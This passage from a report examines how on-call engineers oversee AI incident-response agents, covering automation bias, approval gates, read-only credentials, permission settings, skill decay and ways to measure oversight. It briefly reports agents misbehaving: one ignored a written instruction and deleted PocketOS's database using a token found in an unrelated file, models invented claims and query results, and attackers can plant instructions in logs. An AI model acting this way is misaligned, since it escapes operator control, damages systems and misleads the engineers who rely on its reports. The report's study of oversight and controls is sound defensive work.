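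A model can avoid misleading people by giving no answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians making treatment decisions. They chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own, but only 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. Withholding those predictions raised accuracy to 55%, recovering less than half of the loss.

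The clinicians also became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated, but only if they had not used AI in their practice before. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

An agent that reports "undetermined" could create a similar risk. In the tests on accident investigations, an open verdict counted as the right answer when evidence was missing, but the tests didn't measure how readers would respond to it. If an agent finds no cause for failing checkouts, a new engineer might conclude that the alert is false. The agent would need to make clear that orders are still failing and that the cause is unknown.

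### Security analysts correcting a model's drafts

Security analysts' work is closer to that of on-call engineers. They investigate break-ins, malware and leaked passwords, and record their findings in a ticket. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with 18 analysts at Google, using 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. The analysts wrote or compared summaries of investigations that had already ended, so the study doesn't cover live diagnosis. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is also obsolete.

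In the first experiment, 15 analysts compared the model's summaries with ones that analysts had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They noted factual errors in the model's summary 89 times (42%) and missing details 73 times (35%), but factual errors in the human summary only 9 times. One of the model's summaries included a claim, found nowhere in the ticket, that a project's owner was working to improve security. But in 87 comparisons (41%), analysts praised the model's summary for being more complete.

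In the second experiment, analysts wrote some summaries from scratch and edited 75 that the model had drafted. They reported correcting factual errors at least "somewhat" in 33 of the drafts (44%) and "a little" in another 11. The total, 59%, compares with 42% in the first experiment, so the analysts seem to have noticed errors at least as often when editing as when comparing. However, the researchers had no independent list of the errors, so they couldn't measure how many the analysts missed. The analysts changed less than 1% of the text in about one draft in four, which may mean that those drafts were good or that the analysts checked them lightly.

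In a final comparison, two other analysts preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 116 of 150 judgements (77%) and preferred the originals in 17 (11%). This preference may be partly due to the extra care people take in a study, since the original authors wrote during ordinary work.

These results suggest that people can improve a model's work when they have the full record and checking is their main task. During an outage, an engineer has incomplete evidence and other things to do. Even in the study, one analyst found that correcting a draft with invented facts took longer than starting again, because it meant checking every claim.

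### Checking a model and checking a colleague

John Allspaw and Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs discussed this drawback at an online event in 2026, where one participant asked whether second-guessing an AI is any different from second-guessing a person. Salter (2026) published a selection of their answers that August in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*.

Allspaw replied that engineers do evaluate what their colleagues say, but that they draw on a lot of background, including how the person has performed before, what the person said earlier in the incident and how the person reached the conclusion. Long added that people have an intuitive sense of whom to trust. They give more weight to an engineer who has worked on the system for five years than to a new hire, and less to someone who is often wrong but always certain. She considers AI often wrong but always certain too.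 In her experience, an AI's "wall of text" is much harder to evaluate during an incident than a colleague's brief statement.

The break-even formula shows why the cost of checking matters. Suppose that a correct diagnosis saves the engineer 10 minutes and that acting on a wrong one wastes 30. Without any checking, the agent has to be right 75% of the time to break even. Now suppose that a check catches half of the wrong diagnoses, after which she investigates as she would have done without the agent. The time spent checking reduces the gain from right answers and adds to the loss from wrong ones:

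| Time to check each diagnosis | Gain if right | Average loss if wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 75% |
| 1 minute | 9 minutes | 16 minutes | 64% |
| 3 minutes | 7 minutes | 18 minutes | 72% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 80% |

In this example, a less accurate agent is worth using with a one-minute check. If an equally good check took five minutes, it would be better to skip it, except before a repair that could destroy data.

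The participant's question also raises the fair objection that people misdiagnose incidents too. Google's engineers blamed the wrong bug when its Home speakers failed, and Bluesky blamed an outside provider for its own fault. In Szandała's comparison, engineers without a list of possible causes were right 62% of the time. Teams already cope with this by questioning each other's conclusions, and they could question an agent's conclusions in the same way.

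An engineer can guess that a colleague is trustworthy without checking the diagnosis. A colleague with five years' experience can be wrong about a service that changed last week, and her short statement may give no evidence to examine. An agent's long answer can at least include the queries it ran and the results. Companies can also ask for shorter answers, so part of Long's complaint is about how today's tools present their results.

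Engineers have a harder time knowing when to trust a model than when to trust a colleague. In Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87% of runs on one task and 20% on another. An engineer who had seen it succeed repeatedly on the first task would have had little reason to doubt it on the second. People also diagnose some failures better than others, but their colleagues usually have some idea which ones. A model's strengths can change suddenly with a new version.

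Long thinks AI could help incident responders work out what is happening in a long outage, identify the right expert to call, or notice who has been working too long and needs a break. But she wants it to have read-only access, because incidents are confusing enough without responders having to reverse a strange decision that an AI made at high speed.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Engineers may also misjudge how much time an assistant saves. When another participant said that AI had made incident reviews much quicker, Allspaw cited a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Developers in the trial expected AI tools to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards they believed that the tools had reduced it by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%.

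The slowdown dates from 2025, so it is a poor estimate of newer tools' effect. The gap between belief and measurement is more relevant here, because companies often judge a tool by asking its users. Long herself suggests running a pilot and listening to the engineers. That would show whether they find the tool annoying, but the company would also have to time incidents to learn whether the tool shortens them.

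People don't always misjudge in this way. Kramer and colleagues found that analysts rated editing a draft easier than writing from scratch in 48% of cases and harder in 17%. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, although the difference could be due to chance.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

To notice a wrong diagnosis, an engineer needs to know how the system normally behaves and fails, and much of that knowledge comes from handling incidents. Lisanne Bainbridge, a human-factors researcher, described the loss of such practice in automated industries in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, summarises her argument and applies it to on-call work. Automation takes over routine tasks, so operators get less practice, but they are still responsible for the new and abnormal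 situations it can't handle. They therefore need more skill and training than before.

Sylvain Kalache, a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, argues that engineers safely learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. He predicts that AI will shorten the average incident, but that complex incidents will take much longer because the people handling them will have lost touch with the system.

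The average time to resolve an incident can fall even as engineers get slower at the hard ones. Suppose a team has 100 incidents a year. 80 are routine and take 20 minutes each, and 20 are hard and take two hours each, so the average is 40 minutes. An agent then takes over 70 of the routine incidents and resolves each in 5 minutes, while the engineers, now out of practice, need two and a half hours for each hard one. The average, which is the company's main statistic, falls to 35.5 minutes, although each hard incident lasts 25% longer. The engineers now handle 30 incidents a year instead of 100, and two-thirds of the 30 are hard.

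Kalache illustrates the danger with TransAsia Airways Flight 235. A propeller stopped producing thrust shortly after take-off. The aircraft could have continued on its other engine, but the crew misidentified the problem and it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. A wrong diagnosis quickly became fatal, but the accident isn't evidence that automation had weakened the crew's skills. It isn't a simple example of too little practice either, because airline pilots regularly rehearse such failures in simulators. Kalache has a commercial interest in training with simulated incidents, because he works for Rootly, an incident-management company that has helped to develop them.

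His argument also depends on how much engineers learn from routine incidents. An engineer who has cleared a full disk fifty times probably learns little from doing it again, and she may be better at hard incidents if she isn't tired from being woken for easy ones. An agent harms her skills more if it handles the moderately difficult incidents, from which she would have learned something new. The risk is greater for new engineers than for experienced ones, because new engineers may never acquire the skill.

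### Evidence that skill fades, and that assistants can teach

The life-support experiments offer some support for Bainbridge's argument. Manzey and colleagues found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated aid, which carried out the repairs itself. In an earlier study they cite, participants instead coped better after using a highly automated aid, perhaps because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. These experiments measured how people managed just after the aid stopped, so they don't show whether people lose skill over months or years.

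In *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, from the Tuck School of Business, professors Alva Taylor and Rob Shumsky discuss a working paper on AI's longer-term effect on skill. They see the greatest danger when AI is generally reliable but inconsistent. People have to keep thinking when a tool fails often, and they wouldn't need to take over if it never failed. Today's incident agents seem to fall between the two, since they solve most familiar test failures but miss many unfamiliar ones.

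Training with AI can improve people's later unaided work. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) tested this in cancer diagnosis, using AI that makes predictions about cases. Some participants had AI help only during training, some only during the diagnostic task, and some during both, while a control group had none. Those who had help only in training were 3.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group when both groups did the task without AI. The 95% confidence interval was 0.2 to 6.3 points, so the benefit may have been very small. Having AI during the task raised accuracy by 7.7 points.

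The result does not contradict Bainbridge, because she is concerned about people who stop doing the work. The participants in the cancer experiment had training and then made diagnoses themselves. An engineer who sleeps while an agent repairs the service gets no such practice. If she reads its report the next morning, she may learn which signals it examined and why it chose a cause. Kalache thinks such explanations are useful but no substitute for doing the work, just as watching tennis doesn't teach someone to play.

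New engineers might benefit most from a good explanation. An and colleagues report that Microsoft's troubleshooting guides are often incomplete and poorly organised, and that new staff find them especially tiring to interpret. Palcuie's untrained colleague traced the crashing programs with Claude's help, but Palcuie doesn't report whether the colleague could have found a similar bug alone afterwards.

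Engineers can also pick up false beliefs from an assistant. Palcuie knew enough to correct Claude each time it mistook a lost cache for a shortage of servers. A new engineer who heard the same wrong explanation several times might accept it as fact and be less likely to question it in the next incident.

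## How can on-call engineers stay in control?

An on-call engineer controls an incident agent by limiting what it can change and overruling it when its diagnosis is weak. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from product documentation and companies' descriptions of their own tools. Few of these companies have measured whether these controls help their engineers catch more wrong diagnoses.

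### Read-only access by default

The simplest way to limit an agent is to give it credentials that only let it read metrics, logs and configuration. The cloud provider's permission system then rejects any attempt to change something, whatever the model writes. A written instruction is weaker because an agent can ignore it, as one did when it deleted PocketOS's database. In December 2025, AWS advised customers of its DevOps Agent to grant it only read permissions.

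The restriction does little to hinder an investigation, which consists mostly of reading. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9% of the tool calls made by one Amazon team's agent were reads.

Read-only access doesn't prevent every problem. PocketOS's agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, so engineers also have to keep other credentials out of an agent's reach. Customers can connect their own tools to the DevOps Agent, but AWS makes them responsible for those tools' safety. The agent also doesn't filter personal details out of its summaries. An engineer who believes a read-only agent's wrong diagnosis can still make the wrong repair herself.

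### What the Kiro and Anthropic teams report

Somarouthu is a developer on the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The team's incident agent runs on Kiro, so this is a company's report on its own product.

When an alarm goes off, the monitoring system opens a ticket, and a program watching the queue starts one agent session for that ticket. The agent can read AWS accounts, logs, tickets and deployment records. It also has access to 107 playbooks, each with instructions for one situation. It starts with only an index and opens the playbook that matches, because loading all of them would fill its input with instructions for alarms that had not gone off. A strong model leads the investigation while cheaper ones run searches in parallel. For ambiguous judgements, the system queries models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers differ.

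At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm showed that responses from one model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with a recommended next step and a link from each claim to the query that produced it. It had narrowed the cause to either a production bug or a capacity problem. The on-call engineer had to read the brief and choose, in one sentence, whether to escalate the problem or address the bug. This was still a real decision because the two causes call for different responses. However, this is a single incident picked by the team, so it can't show how often the agent is right.

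A week earlier, another alarm had looked like a capacity shortage affecting a whole model. The agent matched each error to a record of where the request went and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. Checking those groups' quotas exposed a bug in software the service depends on. Claude had repeatedly blamed capacity for a different fault at Anthropic, and a similar breakdown of the errors might have helped there.

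When Kiro's engineers correct the agent, the system stores the correction and supplies it to every later session. This saves them from repeating themselves, but a false lesson could mislead many investigations. The step that captures lessons has already failed once, by accepting whatever text was pending. Engineers already review the playbooks that the agent drafts, and the stored lessons need the same review.

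Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a Claude agent that investigates failures in the company's automated system for building and testing code. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One night, about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag, a switch that turns on a feature without a new deployment, and wrote that reverting it would be safe. A colleague reverted it, and Claude confirmed three minutes later that the error rate was back to normal. More often, Claude proposes a code change that an engineer reviews and merges.

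Claude also uses written criteria to decide which alerts can wait until morning. An agent can do harm here even without write access, because if it misjudges an alert, the engineer may sleep through an outage. Like Kiro's agent, Claude adds to a file of lessons that guides later investigations, and it does so automatically. The author's favourite lesson is one Claude wrote about him after he drew a conclusion from a configuration file without checking the metrics.

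### Approval gates graded by reversibility

When an agent needs to make a change, an approval gate can make it wait for a decision first. In AWS's product, for example, the agent pauses until it receives a decision, which AWS's *ApprovalAction* defines as either approved or rejected. A gate can stop a repair aimed at the wrong target even when the diagnosis is right.

An agent that asks permission for everything uses up the engineer's attention. Suppose it makes 200 requests a month and a proper check takes two minutes, so checking them all takes almost seven hours. If 180 of the requests are for small changes that anyone could undo in seconds, and the agent makes those changes without asking, checking the other 20 takes 40 minutes.

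Grafana Labs' *Incident response and management* describes an assistant that asks engineers for approval before it takes certain actions. An engineer can choose "Always allow" for adding or removing an incident's labels and for editing a task's text or status, but the assistant still asks each time before it declares an incident, changes an incident's severity or deletes a task. When it asks to silence a group of alerts, the request shows the group's title, state and number of alerts so the engineer can check whether it is the right group.

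Repairs are harder to grade than these changes to incident records because the same repair, such as a rollback, can be safe one day and risky another. A company therefore has to consider the target and the current state of the system when it grades a repair.

### Why approval becomes a formality

Suppose that 3% of an agent's proposals are wrong. An engineer who approves every one without reading it is right 97% of the time, so she rarely sees a reason to read them. Approving also takes one click, while refusing leaves her with an unsolved outage and no plan. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much, makes her even more likely to approve without reading.

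In the conference slides *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko (2026) claims that human approval "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. That is a practitioner's opinion, but a survey of 1,100 developers is consistent with it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that 96% of the developers did not trust AI-written code to be correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a tool for checking code. The survey also concerns programming, which lacks the time pressure of restoring a service during an outage.

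Some products let users turn off confirmation prompts. Kiro has a "trust-all" mode that skips them, and its documentation warns against using this mode in production.

The prompt often gives the engineer little information for judging the proposed action. In an example from Microsoft's *Run modes*, an agent has found that an application is slow because of high memory use. It proposes restarting the application, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers two buttons, "Approve" and "Deny". The prompt doesn't show what is using the memory, what else could explain the slowness, or that the restart would erase the memory's contents, which a developer might need to find the fault. Without this information, the engineer's only reason to refuse would be a general distrust of the agent.

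To refuse a proposed repair with a reason, an on-call engineer needs to see an observation that conflicts with the agent's diagnosis, or the harm the repair would do if the diagnosis were wrong. She also needs an alternative to "Deny", such as asking the agent to run one more check before it requests approval again.

### Permission settings in two products

AWS DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent differ in how much they leave to the customer. In June 2026, AWS wrote that its agent's tools could not change resources, except to open tickets and support cases, but it added write actions on 25 August. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) quotes the new documentation and tests it. Microsoft describes the Azure settings in pages including *User Roles and Permissions*, *Tool access policies* and *Execute mitigations*.

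| Setting | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No changes until the customer registers a role for them and switches them on | Investigates incidents and asks before making a change (Review mode) |
| Changes without approval | Never | Possible in Autonomous mode |
| Who approves | An operator | An administrator |
| Available changes | Those on a list AWS maintains | Anything Azure's command-line tool can do |
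| Changes the agent refuses | Deletions and certain changes to permissions, even with approval | Those the customer forbids, though an administrator can create an exception |
| If the agent lacks permission | The change fails | It asks to borrow an administrator's access for that one operation |

AWS limits each approved change in two ways. The customer's role caps what the agent can ever do, and each approval produces temporary credentials only for the approved operation and resources. The second limit is important because the ready-made role, described in AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, allows almost everything outside the services that manage identities and credentials.

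In Takayama's first test, a missing firewall rule cut off a database. The agent proposed adding the rule, but the product blocked the change because it was not on AWS's list, even though the role allowed it. In the second test, the agent added a missing network route after Takayama clicked "Approve". The list prevents some dangerous changes, but an engineer may discover during an outage that she has to make a simple repair by hand.

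Azure's settings are more flexible and easier to get wrong. A company chooses the mode separately for each kind of incident and each scheduled task, up to an agent-wide ceiling that is initially set to Review. Scheduled tasks default to Autonomous, so a company that raises the ceiling for one trusted repair should check its scheduled tasks too. By June 2026, Microsoft was saying that the approval requirement covers operations on Azure infrastructure, while other actions follow the customer's response plan. Engineers therefore shouldn't assume that an agent in Review mode will ask for approval before every action.

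Customers can also attach their own checks, which Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* calls hooks, to run before or after a tool call or before the agent finishes. A hook could reject a diagnosis that lacks a required measurement. But a hook can also allow something that a company-wide rule forbids, so someone should read the log where the system records each exception.

### Budgets for time and queries

A budget limits how long an agent may investigate or how many steps it may take. It addresses over-requesting and searches that make no progress. Snowflake, a data company, has an agent that proposes fixes for failed data pipelines, and a person decides whether to use them. Its sample configuration allows 50 turns and 30 minutes. The company says the agent takes under 16 minutes on average to propose a fix.

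The tests on question answering support having the software enforce a limit, though a limit doesn't help when an agent stops too early. When the agent reaches the limit, it should report what it has established and what it would check next, instead of guessing.

The right time limit depends on what the engineer could do without the agent. In the shop's incident, a 14-minute analysis, the median at Anthropic, would have arrived at 22:06, eight minutes after the engineer rolled back. The shop's agent would need to post an interim answer within two or three minutes, listing recent deployments and failing services, and then continue its analysis. That speed is possible, since an older Amazon assistant, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, posted its first comment a median of 36 seconds after a ticket arrived.

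### Links, rival causes and "cause not established"

An agent can link each claim to the query that produced it, as Kiro's does. This exposes invented evidence, such as the query results that an older model made up for Grafana Labs. The agent should store the result with the query, because the same query may return something else ten minutes later. But a link only shows that the data exists. Claude could have linked its capacity diagnosis to an accurate graph of rising prefill work and still been wrong.

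To address that kind of error, the agent can name the strongest rival cause and an observation that would refute the cause it proposes. For Palcuie's graph, that observation would be a steady number of customer prompts before the errors. Marozzo and Liò's interviewing agent scored higher when it searched for contrary observations, but that doesn't show that engineers make better decisions when they see a rival cause. A model can also pick a weak rival. An engineer can guard against this by asking a colleague to name a rival cause before reading the agent's report.

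When the evidence doesn't distinguish the leading explanation from the alternatives, the agent should report that the cause is not established. Sentry's *Automated agent triage with Agent Tracing and Claude Routines* describes daily reviews of the company's own agent, in which Claude reads the previous night's runs. In a sample report, the reviewed agent had lowered its verdicts when it lacked access to the code, instead of inventing an explanation. That is encouraging, but one model was judging another's work and may miss errors that both would make.

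Models can also overuse this answer, as the two Nautil models did with software faults, and engineers may take it to mean that nothing is wrong. The answer should therefore come with a statement that customers are still affected, a list of the remaining possible causes, and the check that would best distinguish between them.

### Records that let someone take over

An engineer may have to take over if the agent gets stuck, pursues the wrong cause or stops working. AWS's agent keeps a journal of every reasoning step and action. It can't alter recorded entries, which makes it harder for an attacker who has planted instructions in a log to hide what the agent did next.

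A complete journal is useful for the review next morning but too long to read at night. For a takeover, the engineer needs a short summary of the current state:

- which facts the agent has established, and when it last checked them
- which causes it has ruled out, and on what evidence
- which changes it has made, and whether each is still in place
- which commands are still running

In an emergency, an engineer first needs to be able to stop the agent and see what it has changed, because starting a rollback while the agent is restarting the same service can make the outage worse. She should be able to stop the agent and its running commands with one action. Software should compile the list of changes from the commands themselves, because a model's summary of what it did may be wrong.

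Anthropic's agent works in the team's chat channel, where engineers can follow the investigation and add a hypothesis, which makes it easier for them to take over from the agent. Nobody appears to have measured how long it takes an engineer to do this partway through an incident.

### Trial runs without authority

Engineers can learn how well the agent does on their company's services by running a trial in which it investigates real incidents but can't act on its findings.

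Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode, watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switching to Autonomous mode for the patterns that engineers consistently approve. This is sensible only if the engineers read what they approve. Otherwise, the agent would gain authority without evidence that its recommendations were sound. The company using the agent should count the repairs that worked and the diagnoses that postmortems confirmed.

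A few weeks may also be too short. An agent that makes the same repair ten times without an error could still have a true error rate as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate would do this about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Amazon published a longer trial. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, gave an assistant to a team of eight on-call engineers at an internal data reporting service. Over 17 weeks it responded to 232 tickets, 203 from alarms and 29 from customers. The assistant searched the runbooks first, then used other tools such as log searches, and posted an assessment on the ticket. The engineers made all the decisions. In the nine-week second phase, another agent compared the assistant's initial assessment with how the engineers had resolved the ticket and suggested changes to the runbook.

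The researchers wanted to know whether tickets closed sooner and whether the runbooks became more specific. The average time to resolve an alarm ticket fell from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 days in the eighth, which they describe as a possible sign that the assistant worked. But it rose in the second phase, reaching 8.8 days in one week. The average for all alarm tickets was 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. For customer tickets, it was 7.8 and 9.6 days. The assistant was active in both phases, so these figures are not a comparison of work with and without it.

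The runbooks grew from about 61,400 words to 75,700 in the first phase, but a rough measure of their specificity fell slightly in both phases. D'Antonio and Xie are cautious about that measure and note that many outside factors affect how long a ticket stays open. They would have preferred to measure time to diagnosis, but the ticketing system did not record it.

The engineers praised the assistant and pushed to keep it, so a company that relied only on their opinion would have reported a success. AWS, by comparison, advertises its DevOps Agent with reports from customers and partners of resolution times "up to 75%" lower, which is the best result rather than the typical one.

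### Practice incidents without the model

Practice incidents are meant to keep engineers from losing skills, as they may when an agent takes over routine work. An engineer diagnoses a replayed incident or a planted fault with the agent switched off. If the team replays an incident whose cause is known, it can check her answer and compare her time with earlier drills.

Drills also prepare a team for incidents in which the agent isn't available. Kiro's agent runs on Kiro's command-line tool, and the team that uses the agent also runs the servers that handle the tool's requests. If those servers failed completely, the engineers would lose the agent when they needed it, unless it has a separate route to its models.

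There is little direct evidence that drills preserve the ability to diagnose real incidents. Drills take time, and an engineer who knows she is in one is rested and expecting a fault. They should focus on unfamiliar failures and hidden limits, like the cap on the shop's database connections, because agents miss those most often and engineers will have to find them alone.

### The argument over autonomy

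Krafton, which makes the online game PUBG: Battlegrounds, doesn't let AI take critical actions during incidents. At a June 2026 conference covered in TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, Krafton engineer Junghun Kim said that AI can still make wrong judgements and that the risk is too high when an action is hard to roll back. Krafton's AI agents help engineers find causes and draft postmortems.

The company had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in 2026 up to the time of the conference. Its average repair time fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Kim credits the company's wider response system rather than "some sort of AI magic", so the figures aren't evidence for or against AI, but they suggest that a company can repair its services quickly while people still make the critical decisions.

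Another reason to keep an agent read-only in an incident is that the engineer has to keep track of what has changed, which is harder if software is changing things as she investigates.

In an opposing argument published by Microsoft in August 2026, one of its engineers writes that a person is still operating the system "one click at a time" if every meaningful action needs approval. Waiting for approval also prolongs the outage. If the outage costs $1,000 a minute, spending five minutes waking an engineer costs $5,000, while a wrong restart that wastes three minutes costs $3,000. Under the rule for deciding whether to act or check first, the agent should restart the service in this case, even if it is often wrong.

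The same post assumes that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, by mistake or because an attacker has planted text in a log. It therefore recommends controls that the agent can't reach or influence, and reserves human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

Both sides would leave a database deletion to a person, but they disagree about routine repairs such as restarting one of twenty identical servers. The answer for those depends on whether a company can identify in advance which repairs are easy to undo. Anthropic has done this for one narrow kind of change. A separate agent gradually turns on a new feature for more traffic, watches for problems and turns it down again if they appear.

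The case for autonomy is strongest when the agent may take only one kind of action on one kind of target and software checks the result. If the repair fails, the agent should call the engineer before it tries anything else. Repeated attempts like those Stratus makes can disturb a service that an engineer would have repaired differently.

### An approval screen for the checkout incident

An approval screen has to cover the repair as well as the diagnosis. In *Debugging the Debuggers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 257 failed runs by agents that repair code, workflows and services. Their tool identified why the agent had failed in 65% of the runs, but only 22% succeeded on the next attempt. The most common reason for the original failures was that the agent had not properly checked whether its work had succeeded, which happened in 83 runs. Their guidance for a new attempt therefore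 gives a target, an operation, a signal to verify and a boundary the agent must respect.

The same four items are useful to the person approving a repair. This invented screen shows what the shop's engineer might see at 21:57:

| Field | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Impact | 18% of checkouts are failing. Errors began to climb at 21:45. |
| Proposed repair | Reinstall the previous version of checkout. Change nothing else. |
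| Suspected cause | The new version uses too many database connections. Probable, not established. |
| Evidence for it | Connections per order rose from one to two after the 21:40 release. All 50 permitted connections are in use. |
| What would refute it | Connections per order still at one. Measured at 21:55: two. |
| Strongest rival | A database fault. Other services that use the database should then be slow, but they are responding normally. |
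| Not explained | Orders have doubled since 21:30. The agent doesn't know why. |
| If the diagnosis is wrong | About eight minutes lost. |
| Side effects | Discount codes may stop working. The release did not change the format of stored data. |
| How to undo it | Reinstall the new version. |
| Check afterwards | Failed checkouts below 1% by 22:10. If not, make no further changes and call the engineer. |
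| Choices | Approve, refuse, run another check first, take over |

Each measurement would link to its stored query. The approval should apply only to this repair and expire after a few minutes, since the system's state may change before the engineer clicks.

Here she has good reason to approve the rollback. The doubled orders are still unexplained, but a rollback risks little, and she can ask marketing about them while it runs. If the agent had proposed restarting the database instead, the screen would have shown that other services were using it without trouble, so she could have refused and asked for the number of connections per order.

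Twelve rows are a lot to read during an outage. For a rollback, the screen could show only the impact, the repair, the suspected cause and the strongest observation against that cause, with the rest one click away. The full version suits repairs that could lose data. In the experiment with nurses, they gave a prominent prediction more weight than the patient data around it, so the contrary observation should be as large and as close to the buttons as the suspected cause. Nobody has tested this layout on engineers.

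### Measuring whether oversight works

The most direct measure is how often engineers reject a planted wrong diagnosis. A company can replay old incidents in a drill and give the engineer an agent's report that is correct in some cases and deliberately wrong in others. It should not do this during a live outage, where a planted error would delay the repair or cause damage.

How engineers respond to correct diagnoses matters as much as how they respond to wrong ones. Suppose two engineers each see 20 wrong and 20 correct diagnoses, and both reject 16 of the wrong ones. The first also rejects 2 correct diagnoses, and the second rejects 15. The first engineer can tell good diagnoses from bad ones, but the second rejects most diagnoses whether or not they are correct. The company should also time the rejections, because an engineer who needs 20 minutes to spot a wrong diagnosis may already have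 approved the repair.

Twenty planted errors are too few to estimate a rejection rate precisely. Rejecting 16 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%, so a team would have to combine results from several engineers or several months to detect a modest improvement.

Other measures come from ordinary work, and each can mislead on its own:

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it can mislead |
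|---|---|---|
| Time between request and approval | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the screen | A familiar, harmless repair needs little reading |
| Share of approvals where the engineer opened a linked query | Whether people look at the evidence | They can look without taking it in |
| Approved diagnoses that the postmortem later overturned | Errors that got past the gate | The reviewers may rely on the agent's report too |
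| Correct use of "cause not established" | Whether the agent admits gaps | An agent that always gives this answer is never caught guessing |
| Time to take over in a drill | Whether the records are usable | Engineers expect the handover |
| Time to diagnose an incident without the agent | Whether skill is fading | Drills may be easier or harder than real incidents |

For the fourth measure, a company needs test incidents in which the evidence is insufficient. *Building agents for on-call and incidents?*, a blog post by Resolve AI, which sells an incident agent, recommends including such cases alongside those with a known cause.

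A company should also examine investigations that appeared to go well. Sentry's daily review covers both failed and apparently successful runs. In one sample report, about 21% of the examined runs had at least one tool error, and the agent had mostly corrected these itself. A review prompted only by complaints would probably have missed these errors. An engineer could reread a few successful runs each week, starting with those where she approved the repair within seconds.
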